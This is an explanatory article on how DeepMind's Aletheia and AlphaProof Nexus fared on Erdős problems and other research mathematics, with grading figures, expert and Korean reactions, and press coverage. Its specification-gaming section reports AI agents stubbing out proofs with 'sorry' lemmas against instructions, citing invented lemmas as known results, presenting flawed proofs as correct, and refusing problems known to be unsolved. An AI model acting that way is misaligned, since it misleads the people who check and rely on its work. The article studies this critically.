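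Aletheia took its graph from a theorem published in 2020 by the set theorist Chris Lambie-Hanson. The theorem supplies graphs with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any finite piece that needs many colours must be very large. Aletheia chose one in which a piece with n points needs at most about log log n colours. Points of the same colour are never joined, so the most common colour gives an independent set of at least n/(log log n + 3) points, which is more than n^(1−ε) for large n. The team judged the proof correct and the problem non-trivial, although experts already knew how to deduce the answer from Lambie-Hanson's work.

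Outside experts then told the team that this was not the intended problem. In the correct statement, the graph must also have only ℵ₁ points. Without that condition, a much larger graph is enough. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi and again in a 1995 paper, but he misstated it in another 1995 paper, which Bloom's website had copied accurately.

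By then, a different internal model had produced a proof of a stronger statement that Erdős also asked about, in which the unjoined points make up a fixed share of every finite piece. One step was invalid, and the mathematicians repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra axiom about the sizes of infinite sets. They later found essentially the same argument in the 1982 paper and could not tell from the logs whether the model had rediscovered it or copied it. This no longer mattered once they discovered that the question was wrong. Feng and colleagues dropped Erdős-75 from the results and described it in an appendix.

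A milder version of the same trouble affected Erdős-654, one of the four answers that the team still counts as new. As worded on the website, the problem is whether, among n points with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia placed powers of 3 and their negatives on one axis and powers of 2 and their negatives on the other, and showed that every point has fewer than three-quarters of n different distances to the others. The authors remark that such a simple counterexample "makes one wonder how carefully the problem was thought through". Erdős himself had called the question perhaps too optimistic, and in earlier papers he had also required that no three points lie on a line. Aletheia attempted that version as well and got it wrong, so the team counted the answer as partial, even though the counterexample fully settles the problem as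 worded on the website.

### Would Lean have helped?

Lean users discussed the case study in a thread Asher started on 31 January. Of the participants quoted here, only Barreto was an author. Asher was surprised that people had graded the answers, and supposed that Lean contained too little mathematics for a machine to translate every solution.

Joseph Myers thought that the case study understated the value of formal proof. He argued that having an AI formalize its own work could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 technically correct ones, though it would do little to show whether the correct ones were interesting. An AI that could find its own mistakes this way could also try the problems again. Ralf Stephan replied to Asher that there is "not only AI slop but also Erdös slop," because Erdős relied on assumptions that he did not write down, which often makes it impossible to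 extract an unambiguous statement from his text.

Barreto said that he had "made a strong push" for automatic formalization, but that his colleagues had turned it down because of the effort needed to check that the statements had been formalized correctly.

Both sides were partly right, as the four problems show. Erdős-397 is ideal for Lean because the question is precise and the proof is a calculation. Erdős-1051 is nearly as suitable, and a formal proof would have ended the graders' dispute. For Erdős-652, someone would first have to formalize Pach and Sharir's theorem in Lean, and in mid-January Bloom's site did not list a formal version of the question. For Erdős-75, Lean would have certified a proof of the wrong statement. Myers's proposal would have spared the graders many of the flawed answers, but they would still have had to work through the 50 that did not answer the intended question,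 and check the formal statements as well.

On 12 February, after DeepMind's blog post, Franz Huschenbeth commented that he suspected the choice to write the proofs in ordinary prose was "more a publicity stunt". He reasoned that AI was still better at informal proofs than at formal ones, and that a company that wants headlines will use whatever solves more problems. In the long run, he thought, formalization is the only realistic way to verify so many results. Later events partly support his view. Quanta Magazine reports that in May a separate DeepMind team resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, having limited its search to problems that already had a formal statement. Bloom told the magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages, and said of such a paper that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it".

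### The problem threads and Tao's wiki

Outsiders did much of the checking on ErdosProblems.com, where each problem has its own page for comments. Early on Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted a proof of Erdős-333, a question about sums of sets of integers, that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained. They believed it was the first time a language model had entirely by itself resolved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, called the experience "quite gut-wrenching" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

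Feng and colleagues add that the correction came from them, through a user called KoishiChan. Aletheia had found the 1977 paper, by Erdős and Donald Newman, during its run in early December. Holding back the results was careful, but it meant DeepMind had the answer to Erdős-333 for more than two weeks while other people worked on the problem.

Benjamin Grayzel had more success with Erdős-659, which asks for a set of points that has few distances overall but at least three among any four points. He submitted a solution based on a response from Gemini, then checked the forum before going to bed and found that the problem page had turned green and Tao had replied twice. Less of the solution turned out to be new than Grayzel had first thought. The mathematician Adam Sheffer had published nearly all of it on his blog in 2014, in an argument he developed with Ben Lund that overlooked only one arrangement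 of four points. Aletheia had solved the same problem in December, and its team also learned of Sheffer's post only when it checked the literature.

By January there were enough such cases for Tao to start his community wiki on the software site GitHub, which covers literature searches as well as new proofs. The wiki is useful because a first announcement is often wrong about whether a result is new, and contributors can update an entry when someone finds an older paper.

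In a post that pointed readers to the record, Tao described a trade-off between how much the AI had done and how difficult or new the solution was. His range began with fully autonomous solutions, which were short, mostly followed standard techniques and often closely resembled work in the literature. Next came AI modifications of existing solutions, and then complex exchanges in which AI supplied key steps of a moderately complicated new result. The range ended with difficult research papers by humans who used AI for secondary tasks such as code or references.

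Aletheia's results fit this description well. Its solutions to Erdős-652 and Erdős-397 are short and standard, and it found them autonomously. The harder theorem about irrational sums needed both people and AI. This pattern held until May, when OpenAI produced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture that was both autonomous and difficult.

### From nine new solutions to four

The number of new solutions fell from nine as the team searched the literature, and again when they privately showed the solutions to outside experts. The five that remained in the first version of the case study were for problems 652, 654, 935, 1040 and 1051.

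Erdős-935 was then excluded because of van Doorn's earlier comment. The problem concerns the "powerful part" of a number, which is what remains after removing every prime that divides it only once. Aletheia had answered one of its three questions using the equation x² − 8y² = 1, whose solutions give consecutive numbers 8y² and x² that are both equal to their own powerful parts. Van Doorn had posted that construction on the page for Erdős-367 on 20 November 2025. Feng and colleagues checked that Aletheia had not opened that page, and the underlying model's training data ended before the date of the comment. Aletheia therefore cannot have copied the construction from van Doorn, but the first version of the case study had already described the argument as well known to experts.

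The authors were much more suspicious of the solution to Erdős-1089, which they call a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism. Aletheia never opened the Bannais' 1981 paper, but it mentioned the sequel many times in its reasoning.

Only Erdős-935 changed category between the first version and the version of 5 February, which raised the number of rediscoveries from three to four and left the total at 13. The revised acknowledgements also include van Doorn and Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and the most prolific commenter on Bloom's site. DeepMind's general paper on Aletheia came out after the correction, so it reports four new solutions, as does the blog post of 11 February.

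Checking novelty took the team longer than checking correctness because a search for earlier solutions has no definite end, whereas a reader can judge a proof from its text and the theorems it cites. Earlier solutions turned up in places including a remark in a paper on another subject, a blog post, a comment under a different problem and a school competition. Searching for Erdős's wording would have missed most of them, because their authors were not thinking about his problem and used other terms. Finding them takes someone who happens to know the result, and the team could not tell in advance who that would be.

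Failing to find an earlier solution does not prove that a result is new, so Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty" and invited the public to correct it. Searching for earlier solutions turned out to be the hardest part of the work, which they had not expected. Human specialists seldom have to search so much, presumably because they know their own field and hear about what others are doing. Aletheia had worked through 700 problems from many fields in a week, and specialists in each field saw its answers only afterwards.

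## Sang-hyun Kim's remark and the Korean coverage

Sang-hyun Kim (김상현), a mathematician at the Korea Institute for Advanced Study (KIAS), has said that mathematicians want inspiration from AI rather than answers. This is a paraphrase, because the original wording was not available. Kim co-authored both the case study and the general paper on Aletheia, so the remark does not come from an outside critic. Even so, the Erdős results fit awkwardly with it, because the team designed the December run to produce answers and graded it on them.

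### Korean mathematicians on the project

Five of the case study's 24 authors gave Korean affiliations. Besides Kim, they were Jiwon Kang, Hyunwoo Choi and Youngbeom Jin of Seoul National University and Jaehyeon Seo of Yonsei University. Feng and colleagues credit 18 of the 24, including all five, with mathematical rather than engineering work. So for Korean readers, the foreign company's announcement was also news about their own universities.

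One of the results, a research paper that DeepMind presented as a milestone, also came from Korea. Seo and Joonkyung Lee wrote it with Aletheia's help. Lee is also at Yonsei and co-wrote the general paper. Samsung and the National Research Foundation of Korea funded them.

### Answers and inspiration

An answer settles whether a statement is true. Inspiration is harder to define, but it should at least give a mathematician something to use elsewhere, such as a method or a better question.

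An answer can exist for decades without inspiring anybody. Erdős-707, which Feng and colleagues mention in their survey of other results, is an extreme case. The mathematician Marshall Hall published an offhand counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the conjecture. Once somebody matches the counterexample to the conjecture, the question is closed and there is little more to do with it. Much the same is true of the five Erdős problems for which Aletheia found a published solution.

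An AI can also be useful to people who already have the answer. Tony Feng, one of the leaders of the Aletheia project, had calculated one family of constants called eigenweights with two other mathematicians, Yun and Zhang. The problem became part of an internal test for DeepMind's models. At first no model could solve it, but eventually the version of Gemini that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad found the right value. The three mathematicians preferred its proof to their own and used it in their paper instead. This encouraged the team to give Aletheia the general problem, which it solved with algebraic combinatorics. As a project leader, Feng is hardly a neutral judge, but his decision to replace his own proof is more convincing than praise would be.

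Several of the Erdős solutions were fairly routine but gave an expert a reason to look at the problem again. Carl Pomerance's earlier work seems to have inspired GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to problems 401, 728 and 729, and he then returned to the questions in a paper of his own. The rough estimates in Aletheia's proof of Erdős-1051 led to a stronger theorem.

A wrong proof may still contain a good idea, but the figures from the December run can't show how often this happens, because the count of 137 flawed answers doesn't separate those with good ideas from the worthless ones.

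### The paper on independent sets

Lee and Seo (2026) describe two quite different ways of working with Aletheia in *Lower bounds for multivariate independence polynomials and their generalisations*. The paper is about independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no two joined by a line. Physicists use them to model a gas whose molecules repel one another and so never sit on neighbouring points.

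Each point v has a weight λᵥ, and a larger weight makes it likelier that a molecule sits there. To get the total Z for the network, multiply the weights within each independent set and add up the products. If all the weights are 1, Z is simply the number of independent sets, including the empty one. The first theorem gives a lower bound for Z that depends only on the weights and on the number of neighbours dᵥ that each point has:

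Z ≥ the product, over all points v, of (1 + (dᵥ + 1)λᵥ)^(1/(dᵥ + 1))

Three points in a row, each with weight 1, have five independent sets: the empty set, each point by itself, and the two ends together. In the formula, each end has one neighbour and contributes √3, while the middle point has two and contributes the cube root of 4. The product is about 4.76, just below the true value of 5. For a triangle, the formula gives exactly 4, which is correct. Sah, Sawhney, Stoner and Zhao had already proved the theorem for networks in which all the weights are equal.

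Lee and Seo planned the proof of this theorem themselves. They picked a point w with the most neighbours and used the fact that an independent set either leaves w out or contains w and none of its neighbours. This let them express Z in terms of a smaller network, for which they could assume the theorem by induction. Aletheia proved the remaining inequality, which involves only w and its neighbours. Lee and Seo then combined its argument with correct ones from other models, including two versions of Gemini Deep Think, to get a cleaner proof that needs only calculus and some standard inequalities. They write that they "essentially outsourced one key lemma". In Kim's terms, they wanted an answer, and the one they got was useful because they already knew what to do with it.

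The second theorem concerns two independent sets that do not overlap. This is equivalent to colouring every point red, blue or white so that no two neighbours are both red or both blue, with no restriction on white. Three points in a row have 17 such colourings, and the new lower bound is about 16.5. The induction works as before, but w can now be in any of three states, and the remaining inequality is much harder. Plotted against the two weights of w, one side of the inequality is a plane and the other is a surface that curves downwards. The published proof works with the set of all planes that stay above that surface.

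The mathematicians and Aletheia went back and forth on this project. Feng and colleagues call it "AI-guided collaboration" and say that Aletheia supplied the strategy while humans worked out the detailed proof. Lee and Seo are more reserved. They regard what they received as closer to an incomplete sketch of a proof, though one with significant ideas. This is probably the nearest thing to inspiration in DeepMind's February papers, and it was useful only because its readers could complete the proof. Under the grading for the Erdős problems, an incomplete sketch might well have counted as a failure.

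The mathematicians also used Harmonic's Aristotle to check the second theorem in Lean. Setting all the blue weights to zero turns its inequality into that of the first theorem, so the check covers both. Checking a proof formally is different from finding its ideas. In *Mathematics, AI, and Formalization*, a lecture at the University of California, Davis, on 6 February 2026, Seewoo Lee of UC Berkeley and the start-up Axiom Math complained that the distinction between AI for mathematics, formalization and "ChatGPT doing mathematics" is often unclear.

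In the paper, Lee and Seo go beyond their original question and conjecture that the same kind of lower bound holds for every "antiferromagnetic" model (roughly, one in which neighbouring points tend to be in different states). They prove this for networks where no point has more than two neighbours, and their two theorems are further evidence for it. Aletheia's answer to Erdős-397 left no comparable open question.

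### What a bare answer is good for

An answer can save people time even if it contains no new idea. A note on the Erdős-333 page pointing to the 1977 solution would have saved Barreto and Liam Price time and trouble at Christmas, though it would have taught them no new mathematics.

An answer can also show that experts have believed something false. Until OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, anyone trying to prove it was trying to prove a false statement. Learning that it was false would have been valuable even if nobody had understood the counterexample, but the disproof also gave other mathematicians a construction to study and refine. Quanta Magazine describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep, but most of the 13 problems that Aletheia answered are not described in those terms.

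Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* later reported that Price, who is 23 and has no advanced training in mathematics, had used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture that leading mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The proof used a method that no human had thought of, and experts believe the method may have other uses. Kim's distinction between answers and inspiration therefore depends partly on the reader, since the proof that gave Price an answer can also inspire specialists.

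### The Fields medalists' statement

Mathematicians argued that answers are secondary long before AI could supply many of them. Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay on what AI could do to mathematics, with a line from the American mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis, who left academia to found a machine-learning company, considers his best theorem to be one he never wrote up. He mentioned it informally on the last slide of a conference talk and was then too busy to publish a proof. His example suggests that good results can go unpublished, as well as the minor ones that Feng and colleagues had in mind.

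On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a similar argument in the statement "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They wrote that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goals of conceptual understanding and insight, which take time and depend on people talking to one another. They fear that producing true and false statements ever faster could destroy the conditions new ideas need to develop. They also object to AI companies using open problems as benchmarks because, they say, the companies' goals are badly out of line with those of mathematics.

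The statement was prompted by an announcement from OpenAI, not by Aletheia. Hong (홍, 2026), in *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24, explains that it came straight after OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems, concerns the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Just before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of imitating an approach that he and Alpöge had taken months to develop, and OpenAI denied having had access to it.

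Hong's article relies on the news agency AFP. So does Ko's (고, 2026), *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"…최고 권위 필즈상 25인 경고*, which the daily newspaper Segye Ilbo published the same afternoon. Both headlines carry the medalists' warning that AI's solving of mathematics threatens human intellectual activity, and both articles name June Huh of Princeton, a mathematician of Korean descent, ahead of the other signatories. Neither article reports what mathematicians working in Korea thought of the warning.

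A day later, Jeong (정, 2026) asked several Korean researchers about the statement for another iNews24 article, *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (roughly, "AI that uses mathematics as a benchmark is a serious problem"). Park Han-woo, a dean at Yeungnam University, did not read the statement as a declaration against AI. In Park's view, results that an AI proposes can be part of research as long as people check and interpret them and take final responsibility. This is close to the rule that Feng and colleagues had followed in writing up Aletheia's solutions.

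Sang-il Oum (엄상일) of the Institute for Basic Science called the statement very timely. Oum works in discrete mathematics, the field to which many Erdős problems belong, and would welcome language models that helped people understand mathematical structures and methods better, which is close to what Kim wants. But Oum told Jeong that some companies care only about having solved an open problem and neglect understanding the solution and taking it further. Mathematicians traditionally don't rush to release a finished paper. They think about it longer, improve it and then give talks so that others can build on it, and Oum found very little of this in the news about AI solutions. Oum also complained about a growing number of papers by people who use a language model to produce a counterexample to some small problem and don't understand what they are publishing.

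Oum most sharply criticized research that runs a language model on many problems at once and reports solving a few. Oum worried that this could cut off the young shoots of mathematics and leave a wasteland. Aletheia's run on 700 problems would fit the description, but the article does not connect the comment with Aletheia or any other named project. Feng and colleagues had called the Erdős problems an "engaging new type of mathematical benchmark" for AI researchers and expected other lists of conjectures to be used the same way, though they urged caution.

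Whether the shoots are in danger depends on who would otherwise have solved the easy problems, since a minor open problem is a good place for a beginner to start. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, told Jeong that students need the frustration of working through exercises, and that a model that immediately gives them one solution keeps them from seeing the others. But Barreto was still an undergraduate when AI helped him with several Erdős problems, and van Doorn's output has increased.

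## The Decoder's verdict that the agent is mostly wrong

Sang-il Oum objected to researchers who run a model on many problems and report only the few it solves. Seven months earlier, The Decoder, a news site about AI, had included the failures in its headline, "Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't and mostly gets everything else wrong". The article's figures match DeepMind's, but the headline exaggerates both the successes and the failures.

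### What the article reported

The article appeared in February 2026 and covered two DeepMind papers: the general paper on Aletheia and one on how experts used Gemini Deep Think on 18 research problems in computer science, physics and economics. The Decoder listed the successes first, including the eigenweights paper, whose mathematics came entirely from the AI. Then it turned to the 700 Erdős problems, "where only 6.5 percent of the AI's answers were actually useful".

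The companion paper reports some impressive successes. Experts had failed for ten years to settle a 2015 conjecture about an optimization problem, and the model refuted it in a single run with a three-element counterexample. In cryptography, the model found a serious error in a preprint that claimed a breakthrough. Human reviewers had missed that the theoretical definition did not match the technical implementation. Independent experts confirmed the error, and the preprint was then updated. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow produced a whole research paper with eight prompts and said it felt like cheating. The model proved the main result by itself but based a corollary on a statement that is still an open problem, a mistake it corrected after a hint.

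The Decoder's introduction credits Aletheia with refuting the conjecture and finding the cryptographic error, although the article later attributes both to the companion paper. The 6.5 percent figure comes only from Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems, but the phrase "everything else" implies that it also covers physics and economics.

The article is also selective about Aletheia's other test results. It reports 95.1 percent accuracy on 30 olympiad-level problems, up from 65.7 percent for the July 2025 system, and says that Aletheia answered fewer than 60 percent of a set of PhD-level exercises. By leaving out that more than 82 percent of those answers were right, it makes a cautious system look weak.

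### Wrong answers and missing answers

The 6.5 percent is 13 out of the 200 answers that graders could definitely mark as right or wrong. The other 187 were either flawed or answered the wrong question. "Mostly wrong" was therefore a fair warning for a mathematician about to read one of Aletheia's answers. But Aletheia gave no answer to most of the problems.

| Outcome | Number | Share of 700 problems | Share of 200 graded answers |
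|---|---|---|---|
| No answer reached the graders | 488 | 69.7% | – |
| Ambiguous answer | 12 | 1.7% | – |
| Fundamentally flawed answer | 137 | 19.6% | 68.5% |
| Valid answer to the wrong question | 50 | 7.1% | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| – of which apparently new | 4 | 0.6% | 2% |
| – of which complete and new | 2 | 0.3% | 1% |

Aletheia presented a flawed proof as correct for about one problem in five. That is a bad record, but far from getting nearly everything wrong. Somebody competent has to find the flaw in each of those proofs, whereas the agent only uses up computing time when it gives up.

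A less friendly reporter could have chosen much smaller numbers than 6.5 percent. Aletheia correctly answered 1.9 percent of the problems, and its complete new solutions cover 0.3 percent. (The first version of the case study counted five new results instead of four, which would be 0.7 percent.) These figures measure how much of Bloom's list the agent solved, while 6.5 percent measures how reliable its answers were. The Decoder's headline confuses the two, because "everything else" sounds like a count of problems, while the evidence is a count of answers.

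The Decoder's word "useful" doesn't fit the categories very well. Nine of the 13 answers it called useful were already in the literature. Some of the 50 misdirected answers revealed faults in the problem statements, and Feng and colleagues said they would propose revised wording. That would help Bloom's website a little, although it wasn't DeepMind's goal.

### What humans had not done

The Erdős results do not support the claim that the AI "solves what humans can't". Humans had already solved nine of the 13 problems. "Solves what humans haven't" would have been accurate for the other four, but in the first version of the case study Feng and colleagues wrote that the right expert could easily have solved any of the open questions the AI answered. The Decoder's own article reports that DeepMind's researchers considered the solved Erdős problems rather elementary.

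The claim has better support elsewhere in the two papers. Experts had tried and failed to settle the 2015 conjecture, and Aletheia calculated the eigenweights in general, which the mathematicians who first studied them had not known how to do. Even so, the fact that a few specialists have not solved a problem doesn't show that humans cannot solve it.

Feng and colleagues describe a case in which people and AI systems worked on the same question. A group of computer scientists needed a fact about numbers to bound the running time of an algorithm, and they asked number theorists for help. The problem reached Carlo Pagano, who co-wrote the Aletheia papers. After some effort he proved what they needed using Siegel's lemma, a tool with no obvious connection to the question, and several colleagues found variants of the argument. Aletheia then devised its own proof, also using Siegel's lemma, and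 obtained a better bound than any other attempt, human or machine. The computer scientists used it in their paper. This result is mathematically more impressive than most of the Erdős answers, but humans had solved the problem first.

"Occasionally" is a fair word. Feng and colleagues wrote in the February version of their general paper that "success cases are rare" and that several of the research papers came from a wider test in which the AI made no progress on most problems.

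### How 50 correct proofs missed the question

Most of the misdirected answers came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. Aletheia had to guess which meaning was intended because it did not have the definitions on Bloom's site.

Besides the two kinds of convolution, Feng and colleagues mention "strong versus weak completeness". Some mathematicians call a sequence of whole numbers complete if adding up its terms, using each at most once, produces every positive whole number. Others require only that the sums produce every whole number from some point on. The sequence 2, 3, 4, 5, … is complete only in the weaker sense, because no sum equals 1. If a problem asks whether a complicated sequence is complete, a solver who assumes the stronger meaning may need only to point out one small missing number. That proof would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the sums include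 every sufficiently large number.

The word "density" causes similar trouble, and a later DeepMind project ran into it on the same list of problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes the project's system, AlphaProof Nexus, which writes its proofs in Lean. The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. For some sets, this share never settles on one value. Numbers whose first digit is 1 make up about 11 percent of the numbers up to 999 but about 56 percent of those up to 1,999, and the share keeps swinging between roughly these values as N grows. This set has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9, but no density in the strict sense.

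Part of Erdős-741 asks whether a set A for which the sums of two members have positive density can always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The problem doesn't specify which kind of density, and the answer depends on it. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the answer is no for density in the strict sense and yes for upper density. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the version with lower density is still open.

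Other misdirected answers came from faulty problem statements, which usually made the problems too easy. The Decoder wrote that Aletheia had reinterpreted the questions in a way that made the answers trivial, but Feng and colleagues wrote that this was "often (but not always)" the case. Erdős-75, for example, still took a serious argument to solve as misstated.

These misreadings took up a disproportionate amount of the experts' time. Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 did not answer the intended question, and Feng and colleagues report that it sometimes took considerable effort to work out why. A mathematician can find a false step by reading the proof, but finding a missing condition requires knowing what Erdős was interested in.

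### Specification gaming or missing context

The Decoder reports that DeepMind's researchers call this behaviour "specification gaming", a machine learning term for satisfying the wording of a task but missing its purpose. The researchers used the term more cautiously. Feng and colleagues wrote that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if a human expert would see that it was not intended. They said this "aligns with" the known tendency to specification gaming. The Decoder wrote that the AI does this "systematically" and left out the condition that the question be ambiguous.

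Missing context is a simpler explanation, and the case study gives it for most of the 50. A person without Bloom's definitions would also have guessed wrong on some of the problems.

Aletheia's misreadings mostly made the questions easier, but this is weak evidence that it preferred easy readings, because the 50 answers are by definition misreadings that led to valid proofs. Aletheia was more likely to find a valid proof if it misread a question as something easier. If it misread a question as something harder, it probably failed to solve it, and the attempt ended up among the 488 problems without an answer or the 137 flawed proofs. The 50 answers would therefore lean towards easy readings even if Aletheia had guessed at random. Running the problems again with Bloom's definitions in the prompt would be a much better test.

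The density problems also support the simpler explanation. AlphaProof Nexus has to prove a fixed Lean statement, and a validator checks that it hasn't changed it. The Lean files used the strict sense of "density", so the agent couldn't choose another reading. It still answered what the mathematicians then decided was the wrong question. Tsoukalas and colleagues corrected the files to upper density for Erdős-741 and lower density for Erdős-125, and the agent solved the corrected versions too.

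Something similar happened with a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The team used numerical calculation to find a possible counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it worked.

The failures of AlphaProof Nexus, where the task was clear, are better evidence of gaming. Lean has a command called "sorry" that stands in for a missing proof, so that a user can write the outline first and fill in the gaps later. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the most promising attempts at a sample of unsolved problems. The agent had frequently restated the whole problem in slightly different words as a supporting lemma, marked the lemma "sorry", and deduced the theorem from it. It kept doing this even when explicitly told not to. In other attempts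 it claimed that an unproved lemma was a known result from the literature, when it had invented the lemma. Lean does not accept a proof containing "sorry", so none of these attempts counted as a solution, but a system that checks its own work in ordinary prose has no such safeguard.

So it is quite plausible that Aletheia, too, favours interpretations that make a problem easy. Feng and colleagues are right that an expert would have been suspicious, since a famous mathematician is unlikely to ask whether a sequence can produce the number 1, and Aletheia should have been suspicious too. But an easy answer on this list is not always a sign of a mistake, because Erdős did pose some easy problems, including one close to an olympiad question. On the published evidence, missing definitions and faulty statements explain most of the 50 answers, and poor judgement about what Erdős could have meant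 made things worse.

According to The Decoder, the model sometimes refuses to attempt a problem it recognises as unsolved, so the researchers recommend in the companion paper giving it only the problem statement, with no mention of its status. They found that supplying relevant papers works equally well. For the Erdős problems, supplying papers looks much safer, since the bare statement caused the misreadings.

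### First Proof: fewer answers and better ones

Aletheia was soon tested again, on First Proof, a set of ten research questions from mathematicians' unpublished work. The mathematicians released the questions on 5 February 2026 and published their own solutions at the end of 13 February. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* how they ran the agent twice, on two different Gemini models, copying in the questions unchanged and giving it no help. They emailed the results to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline.

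Both of Aletheia's runs produced answers to the same six problems and none to the other four. A majority of the experts judged the better answer to each of the six correct, though they split five to two on problem 8. That is the "6 of 10" in DeepMind's announcement. But the team used its own expertise to choose the better answers, which an ordinary user could not always do. One run got four of its six answers right and the other got five, so nine of the 12 answers, or 75 percent, were correct. The comparable figure in December was 6.5 percent.

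The three bad answers failed in different ways:

- **Problem 5:** One run used an outdated meaning of the "slice filtration", a technical term from topology. Experts agreed that the question was ambiguous. The other run chose the modern meaning and solved it, so this was another problem of missing context.
- **Problem 7:** One run produced a critically flawed proof. It assumed that a shape must have an even Euler characteristic, a number topologists use to describe shapes, if it has a symmetry that swaps all its points in pairs. This holds under certain finiteness conditions, which the proof did not establish.
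- **Problem 8:** Experts found one run's answer inadequate. They found no outright error in the other run's answer, but two of the seven thought that it left out too much detail to count as a proof.

The team ran an additional automatic check on the answers before the experts saw them. The check rejected an answer to problem 3, which is the only reason that problem counted as unanswered in both runs. But it judged the bad proof of problem 7 to be fixable and revised it without removing the error. A stricter checker might have caught the error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an AI checker that rejected this proof in nine out of ten trials and accepted the correct one from Aletheia's other run, after raising and then withdrawing two objections. The researchers had helped the checker by cutting the flawed text down to the first of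 its two arguments and spelling out one condition.

Aletheia's success rate rose more than tenfold in two months, but only part of that rise came from greater reliability. Feng and colleagues had improved both the agent and the underlying models. They also used more computation on every problem than Erdős-1051 had needed, and far more on problem 7. But the First Proof questions were written by living mathematicians who knew what they meant and already had proofs, whereas nobody could be sure that an Erdős problem was correctly stated or within reach. Most of the First Proof questions were lemmas, intermediate steps in a larger argument. In the March revision of the general paper, Feng and colleagues wrote that Aletheia's accuracy was consistent with its results on the PhD-level exercises, which suggests that much of the December drop in accuracy came from the Erdős problems.

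The agent left four problems unanswered by design, either reporting that it had found no solution or running out of time. Feng and colleagues regard reliability as the main obstacle to wider use of AI in mathematics, and suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions if fewer of them were wrong. They named the agent after the Greek goddess of truth for this reason. In December it had withheld answers to 488 problems and was still wrong about most of the rest, so the usefulness of withholding answers depends on how good the Verifier is.

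Aletheia did not take part in the second round of First Proof because the organisers accepted only publicly available models, Nature reported. The organisers tested four systems themselves, one from OpenAI and three from university groups, and sent the answers to referees who did not know which system had written them. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, at least one answer received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. This test was more independent than DeepMind's, where some of the experts were partly affiliated with Google.

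### AlphaProof Nexus: a low success rate without false proofs

AlphaProof Nexus starts from a Lean file that contains a problem and a gap where the proof should be. Several copies of a Gemini model try to fill the gap. After each attempt, Lean reports any errors and the model tries again. The most powerful version can also call on AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system for proving theorems in Lean. This version also keeps a shared pool of partial proofs, ranks them by how promising they look, and builds new attempts on the best ones.

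Tsoukalas and colleagues ran this version on all 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems in DeepMind's public collection. It solved nine of them, or 2.5 percent, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic version without the shared pool or AlphaProof later solved the same nine, though it cost more on the harder ones.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to only seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved four of these. It also settled two of the three parts of Erdős-12 and proved a variant of Erdős-138. The two parts of Erdős-12 that it settled had been open since 1970. In both, the task is to find fairly dense infinite sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. Several mathematicians had worked on them, so they are a better example of something humans had tried and failed to do than most of Aletheia's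 13 answers.

The remaining 344 statements used computing time but gave mathematicians no false proofs to read. The mathematicians still had to check that each solved statement matched Erdős's intention. The team also tried the agent on 492 conjectures about sequences, which Gemini had translated into Lean. Before attempting each one, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence, a test that a definition with the wrong convention would often fail. The agent proved 44 of these conjectures.

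The Decoder also covered AlphaProof Nexus. *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* (Bastian, 2026) reported on 25 May that the system had solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, and its full headline adds "for a few hundred dollars". That success rate was about the same as Aletheia's 1.9 percent, but this time the headline was entirely favourable. Some of the difference is justified, since AlphaProof Nexus's results were new and it had not given anyone 137 flawed proofs, as Aletheia had. But the February headline was based on a count of answers, while the May headline mentioned only successes. A reader who saw only the two headlines would think that DeepMind's success rate had improved enormously in three months.

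### FrontierMath Erdős: harder problems on a fixed budget

The problems in both DeepMind studies varied widely in difficulty, while Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark contains only hard ones. Each model got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent, and the four other models solved none.

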